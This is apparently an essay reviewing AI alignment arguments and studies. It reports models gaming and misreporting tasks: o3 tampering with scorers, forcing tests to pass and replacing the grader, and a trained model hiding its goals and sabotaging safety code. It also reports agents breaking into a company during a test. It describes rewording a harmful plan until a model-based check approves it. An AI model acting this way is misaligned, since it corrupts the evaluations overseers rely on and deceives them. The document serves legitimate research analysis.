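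Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models by having them act instead of compare sentences. An agent monitoring a chemical leak could intervene or wait for legal review. A support agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. A financial firm's agent could answer a privacy question or only link to the policy. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model made 10,500 decisions in total.

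The researchers did not say which choice was right in the main versions. They required a model to:

- give the same verdict however they worded the scenario;
- change its verdict in only one direction, if at all, as the stakes rose;
- avoid choosing almost at random;
- take the better option in versions where everyone involved preferred it and the authorities allowed it.

No model met all four requirements in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success in one scenario also did little to predict success in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

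Libert and colleagues suggest that agents like these are not yet coherent enough for the idea of alignment to apply to them. Three scenarios are too few to support so broad a conclusion, and some of their own results count against it. As the price of the more expensive plan rose, Claude Sonnet's rate of recommending it fell from 96 per cent to 2 per cent. Verdicts moved back and forth noticeably as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. The models responded to relevant considerations, though irrelevant ones also influenced them.

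Failures in the clear versions are more worrying, because nobody can defend them as reasonable choices in a dilemma. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet chose the worse option in more than a quarter of these cases. It sometimes still chose to give details after the legal team had said that the firm's documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. A high score doesn't prove competence either, because an agent could get full marks on the chemical leak question by always waiting unless a manager gave permission, without understanding why a leak is bad.

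### Familiar cases and new ones

These studies mostly support Barnett on ordinary cases. Models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers list, and even small models learn to distinguish moral concerns by predicting text. But in the original argument, the difficulty lies in cases that nobody has labelled. The tests provide much less evidence about those, because the researchers chose the dilemmas and usually described them in a way that made the moral issue clear.

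Models seem to do worse when they have to find the moral issue for themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assessed models' moral reasoning on several dimensions. Zhu and Lazar cite it as showing that models perform at a human level or better under favourable conditions, while Libert and colleagues cite it as showing that models miss what is morally relevant when irrelevant details surround it. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 finding that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer is fairly clear. According to Kierans and colleagues, nobody has a general method for testing whether a model can spot the relevant features of a new situation.

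Rewording a scenario can change a model's verdict, even though it takes the model only slightly outside familiar cases. This would be a problem for anyone who used a language model as Barnett's value function. Suppose a model rejects a harmful plan under 80 per cent of wordings. A planning system that submits the plan once has a 20 per cent chance of approval. If it tries five wordings, and their chances are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance that at least one is approved. With 20 wordings, the chance is almost 99 per cent. The planner could therefore get a harmful plan approved by rewording it, without finding an outcome as strange as molecular smiley faces. Engineers could reduce this risk by showing the model all the descriptions together, or by rejecting any plan whose verdict depends on its wording.

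That would still not answer Soares's question about which outcomes a model would rate highest in a search of all of them. None of these moral tests included such a search. The Center for AI Safety came closer when it searched for the images that models prefer, and it found images that looked like static. But that search measured what made a model "more happy", not what the model judged to be good.

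## Does a model that knows what was meant act on it?

A language model can explain that someone who asks for a faster program does not want one that tampers with the timer measuring its speed, yet it may then write a program that does. People argued about whether an intelligent machine could behave this way long before any existed to test.

### Too clever to misread its orders

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) argued that it could not. The nanny is a machine instructed to maximise human pleasure. It puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, even if they object. Loosemore agreed with Hibbard that such stories contradict themselves. They make the machine too intelligent for anyone to stop, but foolish enough to think that kindness might mean forcing people to accept something they violently oppose.

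Loosemore blamed an assumption he called the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, under which a machine that has reasoned its way to a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning might be wrong. He thought a really intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. If its programmers protested that the drip resulted from a design error, it would have to take them seriously.

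Loosemore suggested that part of the program could compare the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to ask before acting would rewire them without asking first. He had a point, but the answer depends on how engineers build the check. A machine that must get approval before doing anything would need approval for the rewiring too, but if its goal is to collect as much approval as possible, rewiring the programmers would be a very effective way to get it.

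An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, rejects Loosemore's account of what Yudkowsky believes. It argues that Yudkowsky's machine does not have to be certain of anything. The machine listens to its programmers' protests and understands that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. Its beliefs are consistent, like those of a teenager who knows exactly why his parents want him home by ten and stays out anyway.

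Loosemore complained in an online discussion that people had mistaken his point, which was that a machine so incoherent about happiness would also be incoherent about other things, such as how to stop people from unplugging it. That would follow if the dopamine drip came from muddled reasoning, but not if the machine reasons clearly and has a different goal.

### The genie knows

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by a wish, perhaps better than they did, but his argument was about timing.

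Programmers write the goals of a *seed AI*, an early program that will later improve itself, at a stage when neither they nor the program understands human values well. The superintelligence that grows out of the seed will understand those values, but its goals will still come from the seed, and the programmers can't consult it when they write them. If they tell the seed to adopt good values as soon as it is clever enough to know what those are, it will still identify good values by whatever criteria they managed to write down.

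He added that it is easier to make a machine more intelligent than to make it good. When a program reasons badly, facts repeatedly reveal its mistakes, and engineers can reward it for getting the facts right. Answers to ethical dilemmas are much harder to test in a similar way.

Bensinger therefore assumed that a machine has its goals before it gains understanding, while Loosemore assumed that understanding, once gained, guides what the machine does.

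A language model knows roughly what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" before engineers train it to act as an assistant or to complete tasks that a program scores. This is the reverse of the order Bensinger described, and it lets engineers use the model's knowledge in the training. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers.

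Carlsmith argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that this order gives some reason for hope, because human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motivations if the model has them early in its development. By contrast, natural selection could not have used the idea of spreading one's genes as widely as possible to shape what our ancestors wanted, because nobody had that idea until recently.

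Loosemore's assumption still needs separate support. A model that can identify what a customer wants may also be able to identify what a scoring program checks, and training determines which one it acts on. If the reward depends only on the score, only earlier training could lead the model to favour what the customer wants where the two differ.

### Would an agent chase its own mistakes?

A model's idea of what people want will be slightly wrong, even if the model acts on it. In the smiling-faces argument, a powerful machine finds the error and exploits it as fully as it can. Alex Turner objected in 2022 that agents do not usually work like this. People have some ability to recognise a potential friend, for instance, but they don't search for whatever would trigger that ability most strongly.

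Turner imagined a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. If he cares about the work itself, he has no reason to fool her, and when he notices that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in class, he makes an excuse and walks away.

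Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on what someone decides in particular situations. A man who loves sweets may reach for them when he sees them, plan a trip to the shop when he is hungry and salivate when he hears the word. If he stops salivating at the word, he still loves sweets, and he does not start collecting objects that resemble them. Such values influence his choice among the plans he considers, so Turner argues that they don't have to stay reliable under a search for the plan that activates them most strongly.

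He also expected agents that can think about their own thinking to avoid fooling themselves. A machine that wants diamonds might predict that a line of thought would trick it into approving a plan that produces none. It would avoid that line of thought because it wants diamonds, not the belief that it is getting them.

How much protection this gives depends on how plans reach the agent. Suppose one plan in a million would completely fool it. If the agent considers three random plans for each decision, it will come across such a plan about once in 330,000 decisions. If it searches through three million random plans for each decision, it will come across at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Turner's reflective agent would try to steer its search away from these plans, but it has to notice the danger without being fooled by them.

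Critics replied that considering only a few plans is safe only if people know where the plans came from. The plans could closely copy ones that people have already tried, but people will eventually want a machine to do something new. It will then have to pick a few promising plans out of an enormous number, which is a strong search even if the final list is short.

They also pointed out that a machine can learn the wrong values during training. If its trainers reward it for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, it may learn to pursue the pictures too. If they reward it while it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the world with quartz. The quartz would satisfy the values the machine had learned, and would be superficial only by the standard of what its trainers intended.

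Turner accepted that training might instil the wrong values and considered this the main difficulty, but he thought it was a mistake to treat every imperfection as fatal. The man who no longer salivates has lost something minor, while the machine that pursues quartz has the wrong goal. Turner's objection weakens the idea that a machine would search for faults in its own judgement. Even in the euphorics experiments, researchers rather than the models searched for the images, although some models chose them repeatedly once offered them. The objection is much less reassuring about a goal that was wrong from the start, because the machine would use all its ability to pursue that goal.

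Turner's distinction also raises the testable question of whether training with a score produces an agent that cares about the work or about the score.

### Cheating that the model can recognise

On some tasks, a model seems to pursue a high score instead of doing what it knows was meant. The best-documented cases from 2025 are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, mostly in software and AI research.

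In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program searched the running scorer for the answer it had already calculated and returned that. The program also disabled a step that the timing relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 changed the test for whether two results were equal so that it always passed. On a third, it replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success.

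METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Older examples of reward hacking are easier to excuse. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that people would object to how it scored points. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user had wanted.

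Answering "no" afterwards shows that o3 could recognise cheating when asked, but not that it had the user's wishes in mind while it was cheating. The model's private reasoning provides some evidence about that. OpenAI ran a classifier designed by METR on a sample of o3's past work and shared 25 examples, including the 15 that looked most suspicious. In the flagged examples, o3 reasoned about its cheating in much the same terms it later used in its answer. It evidently knew that it was getting around the task, though METR raises the possibility that it saw the task as a game in which people welcome clever tricks.

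The game explanation predicts that o3 would stop cheating if told to. METR tested four extra instructions on one task, 20 times each, and counted how often o3 began by planning to cheat. Asking it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR described the task as helping scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that the scientific story was contrived and that o3 might have seen through it. Twenty attempts are also too few to reveal a modest improvement, but enough to show that a plain instruction did not stop o3 from planning to cheat.

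How often o3 cheated varied enormously:

- Across HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs.
- In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out at about three runs in ten.
- On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

These figures are for an early version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released version. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR probably missed some cases. When it compared its two detection methods on another model, they found five cases in total, of which one method missed two and the other missed one.

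People who attempted the same tasks for comparison could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, which a few did.

These results count against Loosemore's optimism. He expected human-level intelligence to come from something more like a neural network than a logical reasoning machine, and he thought such a system would weigh many considerations at once instead of rigidly pursuing one goal. He was largely right about the technology, but a model of this kind can choose a plan and also agree that it is not what the user wanted, even if it has no doctrine that its own reasoning is infallible.

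His idea of a check looks better. If o3 reliably answers "no" when asked about its own plan to cheat, engineers could have a program ask the same question before every action and block the action if the answer is no. The check would miss the tasks on which o3 answers "yes" about its cheating. It could also stop working if engineers trained the model to pass it. METR points to evidence from OpenAI that models trained not to be caught sometimes keep cheating in ways that are harder to detect. METR suggests fixing the scoring program whenever someone finds a loophole, and not punishing the model for getting caught.

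Cheating was still affecting METR's results a year later. METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A few results on the longest tasks can change such an estimate a great deal, so the wide range does not mean that the model cheated on most tasks.

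### What a model learns from cheating

Cheating on a programming test does little harm in itself. The larger worry is what else a model learns when training rewards it for doing something it knows people don't want. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of this in November 2025.

The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where they knew these methods would work. One method was to exit the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide harmful aims in about half of its responses. When they gave it safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent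 of attempts.

Training the model to behave well in ordinary conversations succeeded, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who judged it only by talking to it would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then repeated the training but added a line to the instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the tricks were the same, so the difference must have come from what the model understood people to want. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats against people's wishes also becomes more like other rule-breakers, including dishonest characters in the text it has read, because it associates them with that kind of cheating but not with cheating it has permission to do.

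This complicates the dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger. The model cheated even though it understood what was meant, contrary to what Loosemore might have hoped. But its understanding did affect what it became as a result of cheating, which Bensinger's picture of a genie with fixed goals leaves out. The remedy is also limited, because a model that is given permission to cheat still learns to cheat.

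The experiment shows what can happen when researchers tell a model how to cheat and choose tasks where cheating will work. The 12 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often released models sabotage anything. Mia Taylor and colleagues found a related effect in 2025 without using Anthropic's tasks. They trained models on harmless examples of cheating, and the models then found new ways to cheat and sometimes behaved badly in unrelated ways.

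### How good do the motives have to be?

Most of the time, models do what people meant. METR caught o3 cheating in fewer than 1% of HCAST runs, and millions of people use language models for everyday work without seeing anything like the graphics-chip program. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easier than they feared.

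Developers have also reported improvements. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models were 65 per cent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invited them. In August OpenAI said that, in conversations typical of ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 2.1 per cent of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 4.8 per cent for o3. The companies measured these rates themselves, and a low rate in conversation may not carry over to long, scored tasks. Small outside tests also found that Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than the older Sonnet 3.5, so newer models do not always cheat less.

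Whether these rates are good enough depends on the work. A model that cheats at random on 0.7 per cent of tasks has about an even chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. That may be tolerable if somebody checks the results. It matters more if the cheating is hard to spot, or if the task is to find out whether another AI system is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a far higher standard in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that a superintelligence with such drives would remake the world into something people would find worthless. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that this would happen if a machine pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible. He thinks engineers should avoid building a machine with such goals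 and aim for one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to escape human control.

Carlsmith argues that getting a machine to refuse dangerous actions is easier, because a refusal applies to what the machine does now and not to how the whole future turns out. An accountant who will not steal is safe to employ even if her idea of a perfect world is peculiar. The machine's reasons for refusing could also be peculiar, provided it refuses whenever a dangerous opportunity comes up. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though people can fool them with pictures that would not fool a person. But people using a photo-sorting program are not usually trying to fool it, whereas a capable agent with its own goal may search for an action that its rules do not quite forbid. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and accepts that strange motives make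 it harder to predict how a machine will behave in new situations.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, noted that AI systems had mostly misbehaved for reasons people could understand, such as finishing the task. He had not seen worrying cases of a system turning against people in pursuit of some alien long-term goal. The cheating that METR found fits his description, since o3 was trying to get a high score. But behaviour with a familiar motive can still be dangerous. In August 2026 METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

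Carlsmith's plan depends on refusals, and "do not cheat" is about as simple as an instruction can be. o3 mostly ignored it on the one task where METR tried it. Models might still be more reliable about serious matters than about test scores, as many people are. To find out, researchers need to measure how often models refuse when breaking the rules would help them succeed but cause real harm. An average over ordinary tasks is little help, because most of them involve nothing worth refusing. Carlsmith thinks that relying on machines with strange drives and more intelligence than people to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He hopes to use less capable systems to find a better method before anyone has to rely on such refusals.
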